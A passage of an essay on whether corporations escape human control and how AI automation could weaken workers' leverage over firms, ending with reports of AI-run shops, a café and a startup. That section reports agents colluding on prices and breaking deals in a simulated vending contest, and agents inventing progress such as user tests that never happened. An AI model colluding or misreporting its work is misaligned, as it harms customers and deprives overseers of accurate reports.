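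Shareholders also lose most of the votes they do get. Submissions fell from 951 in 2025 to about 789 in 2026, and only about 7% of the proposals that reached a vote won a majority, down from 14%, according to EIN Presswire's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026). The Conference Board's *2026 Proxy Season* (2026) puts average support at 24%. Randall's *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (2026) reports 27.9%, the highest in recent years, using data from the voting-services firm Broadridge. Support may have risen partly because people with weak proposals didn't file them. Most proposals are also only advice to the board.

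Small shareholders have very little control over managers, but investors with enough money to threaten a fight over board seats have some. EIN Presswire's *2026 Proxy Season Review* (2026) counts 58 seats won by activist investors, 57 of them through settlements. Boards presumably settle because they think they might lose a vote, so the possibility of a vote gives these investors some influence even if no vote takes place. Whether or not shareholders can control managers, a person is making the decisions.

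### Companies that nobody owns

The better test of whether a firm can escape human control is a firm with no ordinary owners. Northern Europe has many. A foundation is a legal person with a purpose and a board but no shareholders or members, and it can own a company indefinitely. (Whether a company could legally exist with no people in it at all is a separate matter.)

At Bosch, the German engineering group, a charitable foundation holds about 94% of the capital but no votes. A separate trust holds about 93% of the votes. Its partners are a small group of business people, including current and former Bosch executives, who choose their own successors. This arrangement is close to the self-perpetuating management that Means described, except that the founder's family and executors set it up deliberately.

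No group has obviously lost control of Bosch. Its managers did not push aside a crowd of small owners, and the founder's heirs gave up most of their claim deliberately. The foundation's beneficiaries, the workers or the public might have a complaint if the trust ran the company badly, but none of them ever had control. The people who run Bosch have no owners to answer to, but anyone can find out who they are.

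Even when a company is controlled by a foundation that nobody owns, the people on the foundation's board can replace the company's leaders. One such foundation holds about 77% of the votes in Novo Nordisk, the Danish company that makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy and one of Europe's largest companies. In October 2025, after Novo Nordisk had lost ground to an American rival, the foundation demanded a faster change of board than the directors would accept. The chair and six other directors announced that they would leave, and within weeks the foundation's own chair had taken over. Under Danish law, a public authority oversees such foundations and can dismiss their board members.

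In *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose (2004) compared companies owned by foundations, which have no owners themselves, with other companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange. They found that the foundation-owned companies performed at least as well. This can't show that foundation ownership causes good performance, because founders probably don't often hand weak companies to foundations. But it does make it hard to argue that companies need human owners to perform well.

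A deeper version of the worry doesn't depend on ownership. The people on the list of names may only appear to be in charge. If every company has to chase revenue to survive, as Stross argues, then competition determines its decisions and people only approve them. Means found that even insiders often could not say who controlled their company.

Some evidence counts against the idea that corporations already escape human control. *Managing with Style* (Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar, 2003) followed about 500 top managers who moved between large American firms and found that they took their habits with them. Some bought other companies wherever they went, and others avoided debt. If competition dictated every decision, it shouldn't matter much who was in charge. Managers also sometimes give up sales. CVS, an American pharmacy chain, gave up about $2 billion a year in sales when it stopped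 selling cigarettes in 2014, though that was under 2% of its revenue.

But managers' freedom seems to depend on weak competition. Xavier Giroud and Holger Mueller (2010), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, studied American state laws that protected managers from hostile takeovers. After the laws passed, firms' performance fell in industries with little competition but barely changed in highly competitive ones, presumably because competition already kept managers there from wasting resources. So humans control firms, but within limits that competition sets and can tighten. This is the strongest part of Stross's argument, and it matters for AI agents because faster competition could leave everyone less room to act on their preferences.

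### What cigarette companies got away with

Mizruchi (2004) points out that Berle and Means feared managers who were unaccountable to the public as well as to shareholders. Many later social scientists took a far more benign view of the same managers. The cigarette industry is a good test of who was right, because litigation made millions of its internal documents public.

By 1953 several studies had linked smoking with lung cancer. That year Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, surveyed the research and reported to the company that it tended to confirm the link. In December the heads of the main American cigarette companies met with a public relations firm at the Plaza Hotel in New York. A few weeks later the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, saying there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer and promising to put people's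 health above every other consideration. For decades afterwards they paid for research and publicity that made the link seem unproven. In 1963 the chief lawyer of Brown & Williamson wrote privately that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". In 1994 the heads of seven companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

Regulation came slowly. The Surgeon General, the government's chief public health official, declared in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Congress required a mild warning on packets from 1966 and banned cigarette advertising on radio and television from 1971. Federal regulators did not get general authority over tobacco products until 2009, 56 years after Teague's survey.

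The biggest penalty came in 1998, when the four largest tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. They promptly raised their prices, so smokers paid much of it. The settlement also gave the states a financial interest in the companies' survival. When an Illinois court ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond in 2003, attorneys general from more than thirty states asked the court to lower it, fearing they would lose their payments. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the companies had conspired for half a century to deceive the public, but no senior executive went to prison for it. An appeals court had already ruled that she could not make the companies hand over past profits, and her order to publish corrections took effect only in 2017.

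The economist Jeremy Siegel calculated that Philip Morris returned almost 20% a year to its shareholders from 1957 to 2003, more than any other surviving member of the original S&P 500 index. Managers can serve shareholders faithfully and still do enormous harm to everybody else, so tighter shareholder control would not have helped smokers.

The public did eventually make progress against smoking. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, and about 11% do now. People inside the industry deserve part of the credit. Merrell Williams, a paralegal whose firm worked for Brown & Williamson, secretly copied thousands of pages of the company's documents, which reached the press and Congress in 1994. He had access because the company needed someone to sort its files, and he acted out of conscience, or at least a grievance.

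### How much business influences the law

One industry's success at delaying regulation is a single case, though it led to many deaths. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) tried to measure influence over federal policy in general. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about specific policy changes and checked whether each change happened within four years. For each question, they estimated the views of people with middle incomes and people with incomes near the top, and recorded the positions of major interest groups. When they held the other groups' views constant, the views of middle-income people made almost no difference to whether a policy changed. Business groups had nearly twice the estimated influence of mass-membership groups such as trade unions.

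Critics replied that middle-income and rich Americans mostly want the same things, which makes it very hard to tell whose views count. Omar Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the questions, and that the rich got their way on 53% of those, which is much closer to an even split than to oligarchy. This criticism weakens the estimate for business groups less. But that estimate is also a correlation, and lobbyists may prefer fights they expect to win.

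Regulatory capture is a more specific charge, that an agency has come to serve the industry it is supposed to regulate. Gramitto Ricci and Sautter make this charge against the SEC. In April 2025 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, called for sharp limits on shareholder proposals, and less than a year and a half later the agency proposed to abolish the rule that supports them. The timing is suggestive, but according to Mondaq, Paul Atkins, who now chairs the SEC, was already voicing doubts about the rule in 2008. The same events could follow whether business had captured an official or the official had agreed with it all along, so showing capture would require evidence that lobbying changed what the agency did. The distinction makes little difference to the people who lose the rule, but the agency has not escaped human control in either case.

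### Are 69 of the 100 largest economies corporations?

People who think corporations have outgrown governments often cite a 2016 ranking by Global Justice Now, a British campaign group, which listed countries by government revenue alongside companies by sales. Walmart came tenth, ahead of Spain and Australia. An older ranking, published by the Institute for Policy Studies in 2000, compared companies' sales with countries' gross domestic product (GDP) and put 51 corporations in the top 100.

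Comparing sales with GDP is a mistake, because GDP counts only the value each business adds. If a supermarket buys milk for 80p and sells it for £1, its sales are £1 but it has added only 20p. When the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development redid the ranking in 2002 using value added, the number of corporations in the top 100 fell to 29. The largest, ExxonMobil, came 45th.

Comparing sales with government revenue makes more sense, since both measure income. But Walmart was passing about three-quarters of its sales on to suppliers, while Spain could decide how to spend its taxes, within the limits of its commitments. The next three companies on the list, State Grid, China National Petroleum and Sinopec, belong to the Chinese state, so it is odd to count them as evidence that companies have overtaken states. The figure of 69 is correct, but budgets are a poor measure of control.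 Spain can fine Walmart, tax it or ban it from the country, and Walmart can't do any of those things to Spain.

### How companies die, and who gets punished

Most successful corporations don't entrench themselves and last, which one might expect them to do if corporations were escaping control. Madeleine Daepp and colleagues (2015), in *The Mortality of Companies*, studied more than 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. The half-life was about ten years, so about half of listed companies would still exist after a decade and a quarter after two. The risk of disappearing was about the same for old companies as for young ones, and it varied little between industries.

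This is good evidence against the idea that a company could live forever and gradually take over the world. But "death" here means that a company stopped reporting sales, most often because of a merger or takeover, after which its factories, staff and brands often carried on under another name. Other companies, not voters, ended most of these firms. Business as a whole can become more powerful even when individual firms don't last long.

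Evidence that people deliberately punish executives is more relevant. The consultancy PwC found that 17.5% of chief executives at the world's 2,500 largest listed companies left in 2018, and that boards had forced out about a fifth of those who left. Courts sentenced Bernard Ebbers of the telecoms company WorldCom to 25 years in prison for fraud and Jeffrey Skilling of the energy trader Enron to 24. John Kapoor, who founded the opioid maker Insys, got five and a half years for a scheme to bribe doctors.

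Governments can also break up or replace a company. The United States split Standard Oil into 34 companies in 1911 and forced AT&T to give up its local telephone business in 1984. In November 2025 a bankruptcy judge approved a plan to replace Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid OxyContin, with a new company that must work for public benefit. The Sacklers, who owned Purdue, are to pay up to $7 billion, although none of them has faced criminal charges.

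Politicians have made even the largest shareholders back down. When BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street began supporting some environmental and social proposals, Republican state treasurers withdrew billions of dollars from BlackRock, and attorneys general in more than a dozen states accused the managers of breaching their duties. All three retreated, and Vanguard supported none of these proposals in 2024. Gramitto Ricci and Sautter describe this as one part of an elite disciplining another, which may be fair, but many of the people applying the pressure were elected officials.

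But governments rarely use their strongest powers. The law professor Brandon Garrett studied agreements from 2001 to 2014 in which American prosecutors let a company avoid conviction, usually in return for a fine and promises of reform. They also prosecuted any of the company's employees in only about a third of the cases. In 2001 an appeals court overturned an order to split up Microsoft. In September 2025 a judge who had found that Google held an illegal monopoly in search declined to make it sell its Chrome browser. Governments can control corporations, but they act slowly and tend to do so after the damage is done.

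### Control by some people at the expense of others

Corporations have not escaped human control. Many have escaped the control of their small shareholders, and some have escaped public control for decades, but in all these cases identifiable people were in charge and could have chosen differently. Control by some humans at the expense of others is a serious problem, and it may not matter much to someone with lung cancer that a human approved the cigarette advertising. But such control still differs from control by nobody, because a court can imprison an executive, a foundation can replace a board, and a paralegal can leak company files.

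These remedies all work on people inside or behind the company, so the history of corporations can't show how well the public could control an AI-run company with few such people. If regulators investigated a company and couldn't find anyone who could have decided differently, that would be a sign that the remedies no longer had a person to work on.

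## Whether firms will still need human workers

Most people inside a company are there because it needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues think this need explains much of why companies have served people fairly well, and it is what AI agents threaten most directly. If agents can do the jobs for less, a company may still have shareholders and regulators but lose most of the people who could refuse to carry out its decisions.

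### What workers can do to a firm

A firm that needs workers has to pay them. In the United States, a little over half of what businesses produce goes to workers as pay. Most people own few shares or none, so wages are their main source of income, and they get this money without having to organise. But paying wages doesn't make a firm treat outsiders any better, as cigarette companies showed by paying their workers while harming smokers.

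Workers can influence what a firm does by stopping work together. On 30 December 1936, workers sat down inside two General Motors body plants in Flint, Michigan, and refused to leave. Many of the company's other factories couldn't build cars without the bodies made there, and the company couldn't bring in replacement workers while strikers held the machines. By early February General Motors was making hardly any cars, and on 11 February it agreed to recognise the United Auto Workers union. The strikers also depended on Michigan's governor, who sent the National Guard to Flint but would not order it to clear the plants.

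The more a strike costs a firm, the more power it gives workers, and machines can reduce that cost. In January 1986, about 5,500 print workers went on strike at Rupert Murdoch's British newspapers. Murdoch had built a new plant at Wapping in east London, where journalists could type articles straight into a computer and members of an electricians' union could run the presses. He dismissed the strikers, the papers kept coming out, and the print unions gave up after about a year. Recent laws had also restricted what the unions could do, so technology doesn't explain all of the difference from Flint, but it was why Murdoch could do without the typesetters.

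Workers can also strike to keep firms from automating their jobs. In October 2024 about 45,000 American dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days. Their next contract raised pay by about 62% over six years and restricted automation. Such terms bind only the employers who sign them, and most American workers have no union to demand them.

A single employee can sometimes restrain a firm by refusing an order or reporting a crime. Bernard Ebbers of WorldCom might never have gone to prison without Cynthia Cooper, who ran the company's internal audit department. In 2002 she and her colleagues found that WorldCom had been recording ordinary running costs as investments, which made it look far more profitable than it was. The finance chief asked her to postpone the audit, but she carried on and took the evidence to the board's audit committee. That June, WorldCom fired the finance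 chief and disclosed $3.8 billion of false accounting.

The fraud had lasted more than a year because other employees had gone along with it. Betty Vinson, an accountant, objected to the false entries and thought about resigning. WorldCom needed somebody to enter the numbers, but she needed the job more than the company needed her in particular, because her family depended on her salary. She stayed and made the entries, and later went to prison for five months.

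Cooper's case is not isolated, though. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, and found that employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission did.

### When AI can do the same work for less

Suppose a firm earns 100 a year and pays 60 of it in wages. An AI system then becomes able to do all the same work equally well for 30. The workers can't keep earning 60 for long, because the firm could save 30 by replacing them, and if it doesn't, a competitor that does can undercut it. They might keep their jobs by accepting a pay cut, but their total wages can't stay above 30.

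If the cost of the AI halves every year, the ceiling on wages is 15 after one year and 7.5 after two. If the same workers need 10 for food and housing, they can no longer live on the 7.5 the firm would still pay them. A minimum wage of 12 wouldn't help them, because the firm would buy the AI instead.

AI might also make the things that workers buy cheaper. Suppose half of the 10 that workers need to live on goes on goods whose prices halve every year along with the cost of the AI, and the other half goes on rent and energy, which stay the same price. After two years the cost of living is 6.25, so workers can just about live on a wage of 7.5. A year later the cost of living is about 5.6, but the wage ceiling has fallen to 3.75. Cheaper goods therefore delay the point at which wages no longer cover the cost of living by about a year, or less if data centres push up the price of land and energy.

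The example assumes that the AI can do the whole job and that the firm can buy as much AI as it wants at the market price. Economists who expect people to keep good jobs usually reject one of these assumptions.

### Comparative advantage

People may keep working even if AI is better than them at everything, provided there isn't enough AI to do all the work. Economists call the reason comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs the secretary, because any hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend operating. The economics writer Noah Smith applied this to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He argued that computing power will always be limited, so AI will be used where it is most valuable and people will do other work.

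Suppose an hour on a computer chip can produce either drug research worth £50 or ten tax returns. A person can't do the research but can do one tax return an hour. Each return done on the chip uses six minutes that could have produced £5 worth of research. So a customer should be willing to pay a person up to £5 for a tax return, even though the chip is ten times as fast. In general, a person can earn at most *p*/*k* an hour, where *p* is the value of an hour on the chip in its best other use, and *k* is the number of hours of the person's work the chip can do in an hour.

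This argument is valid and shows that people could find work as long as chips are scarce, but it sets no minimum for *p*/*k*. If better software lets the chip do 100 returns an hour, the person can earn at most £0.50. If manufacturers make so many chips that an extra hour is worth only £2, the person can earn at most £0.20 even at the old speed.

Pay could also go up. If AI became ten times better at drug research and no better at tax, *p* would be £500 and the person could charge £50. Smith's optimism about wages depends on something like this happening and lasting. But if a chip can earn £500 an hour, manufacturers have a strong reason to make more chips until an extra one earns much less. Matthew Barnett makes a broader version of this objection in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), arguing that AI workers could multiply faster than the factories and equipment that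 make labour productive, which would lower human workers' pay too. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly all the work people can.)

Horses had a comparative advantage too. A horse must have been able to do some hauling that would free a lorry for a better job. But when a horse's work was worth less than its feed, farmers stopped keeping it. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Unlike horses, people can own things and vote, and Smith suggests that governments could limit how much energy AI uses if it began to price people out. That might well work, but people would then be relying on politics to protect them because their labour no longer did.

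Comparative advantage also gives workers little power over a firm. If the tax preparers earning 50p went on strike, their employer could have the chip prepare the tax returns instead and lose almost nothing. So comparative advantage would keep people employed, but it wouldn't guarantee them a living wage or the ability to strike effectively.

### Work that AI can't do

A more promising reply is that AI won't be able to do every job. Some physical work may stay too difficult for robots. Customers may insist on a human priest or a live musician, and the law may require a human judge.

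If a product needs both human and machine work, cheaper machines can raise the value of the human part. Suppose AI makes designing a house almost free. More people can then afford to build, so bricklayers get more work and can charge more. But if enough architects who have lost their jobs learn to lay bricks, bricklayers' pay stops rising and may fall.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models a whole economy in which work consists of many tasks of varying difficulty and machines take over the easier ones first. As long as the remaining human tasks can occupy everyone, workers are scarce and earn more than a machine would. Once too few of those tasks remain, some people have to compete with machines at work that machines can do. In the model, this lowers everyone's wage to what a machine would earn, so wages can collapse while some tasks still need people.

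Wages also depend on how fast firms build up capital. More equipment raises demand for workers to do the tasks machines can't, which is roughly how wages recovered in Allen's account of the Industrial Revolution. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, describes a race between automation and capital accumulation, and warns that wages may fall if automation is too fast, even if some tasks are never automated.

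Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In the one closest to past experience, automation proceeds slowly, some tasks always remain for people, and wages keep rising. In their baseline AGI scenario, machines can do every task within 20 years. Wages rise slightly at first, then collapse before automation is complete, while the economy later grows 18% a year. In the aggressive AGI scenario, full automation takes five years and wages collapse after about three.

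The fourth scenario starts with a burst of automation that covers a large share of tasks. Wages collapse early because firms don't yet have enough capital to employ everyone at the remaining tasks, which form a long tail of difficult work. Korinek and Suh find that as automation slows and capital builds up, wages recover and start growing again.

These scenarios are illustrations, and their numbers depend on how many very difficult tasks the model assumes there are, which nobody knows. The model also treats workers as interchangeable, whereas a real architect may never make a decent bricklayer, so skilled bricklayers could do well for longer than it implies. Still, the scenarios show that anyone relying on this reply has to believe that enough work will resist automation to keep most people busy, and that automation will be slow enough for investment to keep up.

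The recovery in the fourth scenario may also come too late for some purposes. If workers lose their power over firms for twenty years, firms and governments will make many decisions in the meantime, possibly including who owns the machines.

### What has happened to jobs so far

American workers received 53.0% of what businesses produced in the third quarter of 2026, the smallest share since the series began in 1947, according to preliminary figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Their hourly pay rose by 1.0% over the year after inflation, but output per hour rose by 2.1%, so workers became slightly better off while losing ground relative to the economy.

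AI can't explain most of this decline. Workers' share was above 60% for most of the second half of the twentieth century and had already fallen below 58% by the early 2010s, a decade before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Economists have blamed foreign competition and the growth of a few very profitable firms, among other things. Total hours worked also rose 0.2% in the year to late 2026, which one would not expect if firms were replacing workers on a large scale.

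The best-known evidence that AI has affected jobs concerns young workers and comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The paper uses payroll records from ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, and sorts occupations by how much of the work a language model could take over. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while in the other three-fifths it rose by about 10%. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as it did in the others (89 workers rather than 110 for every 100 in 2022). The gap was 15% in July 2025.

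Firms reduced the number of young people in jobs exposed to AI mainly by hiring fewer of them rather than letting more go. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them; where they use it more as an aid, employment is flat or rising. Older workers in exposed jobs saw no comparable decline, and overall employment in the sample grew by 6%.

Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler suspect that remote work explains much of the fall in junior hiring that has been attributed to AI. The two are hard to separate because many jobs that are highly exposed to AI, such as software development and management consulting, can also be done from home, while jobs such as electrical work are not very exposed to either. Firms whose staff work remotely may find beginners harder to supervise and slower to learn, and so prefer experienced workers. Their 2026 paper, *The Broken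 Ladder*, tests this using 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Taken separately, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predict a similar fall in the junior share of new hires, about five percentage points for a large difference in exposure. When the paper analyses both together, the effect of remote work remains, but the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero.

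The timing also fits the remote work explanation. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the junior share of hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. But as the title implies, remote work and AI may both have contributed. Remote work may have turned junior office jobs into sets of written tasks that an AI system can do.

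When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to their analysis, the employment gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrank only from about 18 percentage points to 15. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation made a much bigger difference, cutting the gap to 9 points. Adjusting for remote work and interest rates as well left a gap of 8 points, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The education adjustment is hard to interpret, because AI may be reducing employment in graduate jobs precisely by doing what graduates learn to do. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the results descriptive patterns and say they can't yet tell how much of them AI has caused.

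The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Lambert and Schindler look at how firms divide their hiring between junior and senior people, and only up to 2025, while the payroll study counts how many young people have jobs. Lambert and Schindler also say their results don't rule out large effects of AI on work. Firms seem to have become less willing to hire beginners for office jobs, and AI is a plausible but unproven part of the reason.

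None of this shows that firms can do without workers. A firm that hires only experienced people still depends on them, and will find them harder to replace in ten years if few beginners are learning the job now. That could give experienced workers more power for a while, unless AI systems can do their jobs by then.

### Businesses run by AI agents

Employment figures mostly show what happens when people use AI as a tool. A few small trials have tested more directly what firms still need people for by putting AI agents in charge of whole businesses. Most of these trials involve Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents this way.

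For *Project Vend* (2025), the AI developer Anthropic let its model Claude run a shop in the company's San Francisco office, consisting of a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message. It lost money in the first phase, when it sold tungsten cubes below cost and let customers talk it into discounts. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, but noted that AI doesn't have to be perfect for firms to adopt it, as long as it is competitive with people at a lower cost.

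For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius better records of customers and costs, and opened machines in New York and London. It also added one agent to design merchandise and another to act as chief executive. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. The most helpful change was requiring Claudius to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The chief executive agent was less useful because it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

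People still stocked the shelves, delivered the goods and checked every purchase. They also caught mistakes that could have got a real company into trouble. The agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans onion futures. Claudius offered another employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Wall Street Journal reporters who got their own version of the shop manipulated the agent into giving away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

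Andon Labs also runs a simulation called Vending-Bench, which removes the physical work. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year and must handle dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands. The score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000.

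The newest results, from August 2026, come from a contest in which three models ran competing vending machines on the same simulated street. Claude Opus 5 did best, averaging $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That is less than a fifth of the human estimate, though the comparison is unfair if the three machines had to share customers who would all have gone to a single machine. Nobody supervised the agents while they traded, but because the machines were simulated, nobody had to restock them either.

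The agents could email each other, and they began coordinating their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model made by OpenAI, proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Real American companies would be committing a crime if they agreed on a minimum price. They would also need employees to arrange the agreement and keep quiet about it. Some employees report wrongdoing, as Cooper did at WorldCom, but many managers have joined cartels instead.

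An AI agent can refuse orders too, as Claudius did when it turned down requests for harmful substances. But a firm chooses which agent to use and writes its instructions, so it could pick one that objects less. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson says developers are increasingly training models to be "more ruthless" in following goals (quoted in Barmann, 2026, *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*).

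In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a physical shop in San Francisco and put Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, in charge. Luna got $100,000 and a company credit card. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. The rent alone would use up the $100,000 in just over a year. Luna chose the products, advertised for staff, interviewed applicants and hired two. It also got their schedules wrong and placed large unnecessary orders. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted a profit within three months and that the founders thought this unlikely. Early reports described the shop as profitable, but by September a visitor found no customers and a business losing money fast, according to an account Slashdot passed on.

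People staffed the shop, and the founders supervised Luna, the agent that managed it. One employee kept turning up late, which left the shop closed for hours. Luna did nothing about it for months because the staff handbook it had written was no longer in its memory. After Andon Labs reminded it of the handbook, Luna dismissed the employee, then recommended a replacement who had missed the first interview. Barmann suspects that the humans led Luna to the decision. Fortune (2026) reports that Petersson describes these businesses as having no human "decision-makers", but that seems too strong if people at Andon Labs had to step in before Luna dealt with the lateness.

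The same month, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm run by an AI agent called Mona. Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026) describes how Mona set the menu, found suppliers, applied for permits and hired the person who worked on site. People made and served the coffee, and Mona ran about every half hour to handle messages and tasks, so it was usually inactive when a customer came in.

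The café was still losing money in November. On most days it made fewer than ten sales, and on many of those days running Mona cost at least as much as the café took in, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. That doesn't prove AI managers are expensive, since so few sales wouldn't pay for a human manager either. But Mona seems to have driven customers away. Unsold pastries were going to waste over the summer, so it stopped ordering fresh food altogether. One of the two baristas, who had no power to order food himself, said that people came in at lunchtime, found nothing to eat and left, according to the Vietnamese news site Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026).

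In 2025 the journalist Evan Ratliff founded HurumoAI, a software startup where all his colleagues were AI agents. He described it in the Wired article *All of My Employees Are AI Agents, and So Are My Executives*. The agents could send emails, make phone calls and write code. After about three months the company had a working prototype of a website that does users' idle browsing for them and then sends a summary.

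Ratliff had to keep the agents working, because they did nothing when left alone, but he sometimes had to stop them too. When he joked about a company retreat, they exchanged more than 150 messages planning it, until they had used up the credit he had paid for. They also invented progress, including user tests that never took place. Maty Bohacek, a Stanford student, helped by writing software that gave the agents a memory and limited how long they could talk in meetings. So even with no physical work to do, the company needed someone to decide what should happen next and check that it was done.

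In the shop and the café, AI took over the manager's job and left people the manual work. The café depends on its baristas, who could close it by staying home, but Mona could advertise for replacements the same day. Changes to what these businesses did came from the people who owned or built them. Those people would have less reason to step in if the agents made fewer mistakes, and the agents have been improving.

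### Does the need for workers still protect people?

Needing workers has restrained firms. This need gave people most of their income, let the strikers in Flint stop General Motors, and put Cooper in a position to expose WorldCom. The restraint was much stronger when workers could act together and the state didn't force them back to work, but it was never strong enough to make firms treat everyone well.

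AI agents could remove firms' need for human workers, though they haven't yet. Every business in these trials still needed people, and firms in general still employ almost as many as ever. But the protection this need gives people could disappear long before the jobs do. It depends on what a firm loses when its workers leave, and that loss shrinks as the cost of replacing them with AI falls, even if the firm never replaces them. Comparative advantage doesn't prevent this, though it might be prevented if there is enough work that AI can't do. Anyone who expects AI to do most work cheaply therefore can't count on the need for labour to protect people from displacement as it did under corporations.

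If workers had lost the protection that comes from firms needing them, pay for some kind of work might begin to follow the price of the AI that can do it, or an industry's output might not drop even if most of its workers went on strike for a month. Either would be a clearer sign of that loss than a fall in labour's share of income.

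## Whether firms will still need human customers and owners

The argument that an economy run by AI agents would still need human customers is mostly wrong. The argument that it would still need human owners is much stronger, but it works only for people who own something and manage to keep it. Many people find these arguments reassuring because people who lost their power as workers would still buy what firms make and own their shares. They reason that a company that sells nothing goes bust, and that its profits have to go to somebody.

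### What customers can do to a firm

Customers can make a firm reverse a decision quickly. In April 1985 Coca-Cola replaced its old recipe with a sweeter one. Thousands of people complained, and the company brought the old recipe back 79 days later, without a strike or a law. But customers mostly use this power to get products they like. Smokers kept buying from companies that lied to them, partly because nicotine is addictive, and few shoppers check whether a firm is harming strangers.

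Customers also need money, and most of them get it from wages. But a single firm has little reason to keep paying people just so that they can remain customers. Suppose a car maker pays £100 million in wages, and its workers spend £5 million of that on its cars. If it replaces them with AI that costs £30 million, it saves £70 million and loses at most £5 million in sales. If every firm does the same, together they may put most of their customers out of work, but no firm can prevent this by keeping its own staff.

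Whether the firms would then run out of buyers depends on what counts as a buyer. Final demand is spending on goods for their own sake or for investment, rather than on inputs used up in making other goods. The steel in a car is an input, but a family's purchase of the car is final demand, and so is the car maker's purchase of a robot it will use for years.

American households account for most final demand in their country. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at around 70% of gross domestic product (GDP). The economist Anton Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, divides American spending in mid-2018 into 68% consumption, 18% investment and 17% government. (The total exceeds 100% because the country imported more than it exported.)

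The household share doesn't have to be that high. In China, households have long bought only about 40% of what the country produces, and investment has taken a similar share, yet the economy grew very fast for decades. Much of that investment was meant to serve consumers later or abroad, and some of it was wasted. Still, firms can evidently sell a great deal to other firms.

### An economy that sells to itself

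Scott Alexander considered the extreme version of this possibility in his 2016 Slate Star Codex essay "Ascended Economy?" He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor believes in technology, the workers are supporting their families, the chief executive wants a yacht and the shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother eventually buys one of the cars to drive her child to soccer practice.

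The company then replaces the inventor with an algorithm that improves battery designs, the workers with robots, and the chief executive with software that runs the business. Each change raises profits. Next, an investment fund run by an algorithm buys the company, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated firms. If this happens everywhere, algorithm-run banks lend to algorithm-run companies that sell to one another, and the economy keeps growing without human customers or owners.

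In Alexander's smallest example, one company turns steel into mining robots, and another uses mining robots to produce steel. Each accepts payment in money or in the other's product. They could trade forever, even if no one else wanted steel or robots.

Alexander then raises an objection to his own story. The first companies must have sold things to people, and the next ones must have sold things to those companies, so every chain of firms begins with human demand. People also put up the money for the first companies, which makes them the "stockholders of last resort" even when funds and holding companies come between. A closed loop of companies selling only to each other would serve no human demand, so it should form only by accident or because some rich person wanted one. He is not sure about this, and at one point asks his readers whether he has it right.

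The objection shows how firms originated, which doesn't determine whom they will serve in the future. For example, investors funded Britain's canals to carry coal, but most of the boats on them today carry holidaymakers.

Alexander also worries about drift. If a hundred layers of firms separate a mine from the nearest consumer, and each serves the next slightly badly, the mine might end up doing something no consumer wants. If each layer met 99% of the next one's needs and the shortfalls compounded, only about 37% would be met after a hundred layers. But shortfalls in a real supply chain don't simply compound, because a car maker that gets bad steel finds another supplier. So the worry is serious only where buyers can't tell good products from bad ones.

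### The loop in numbers

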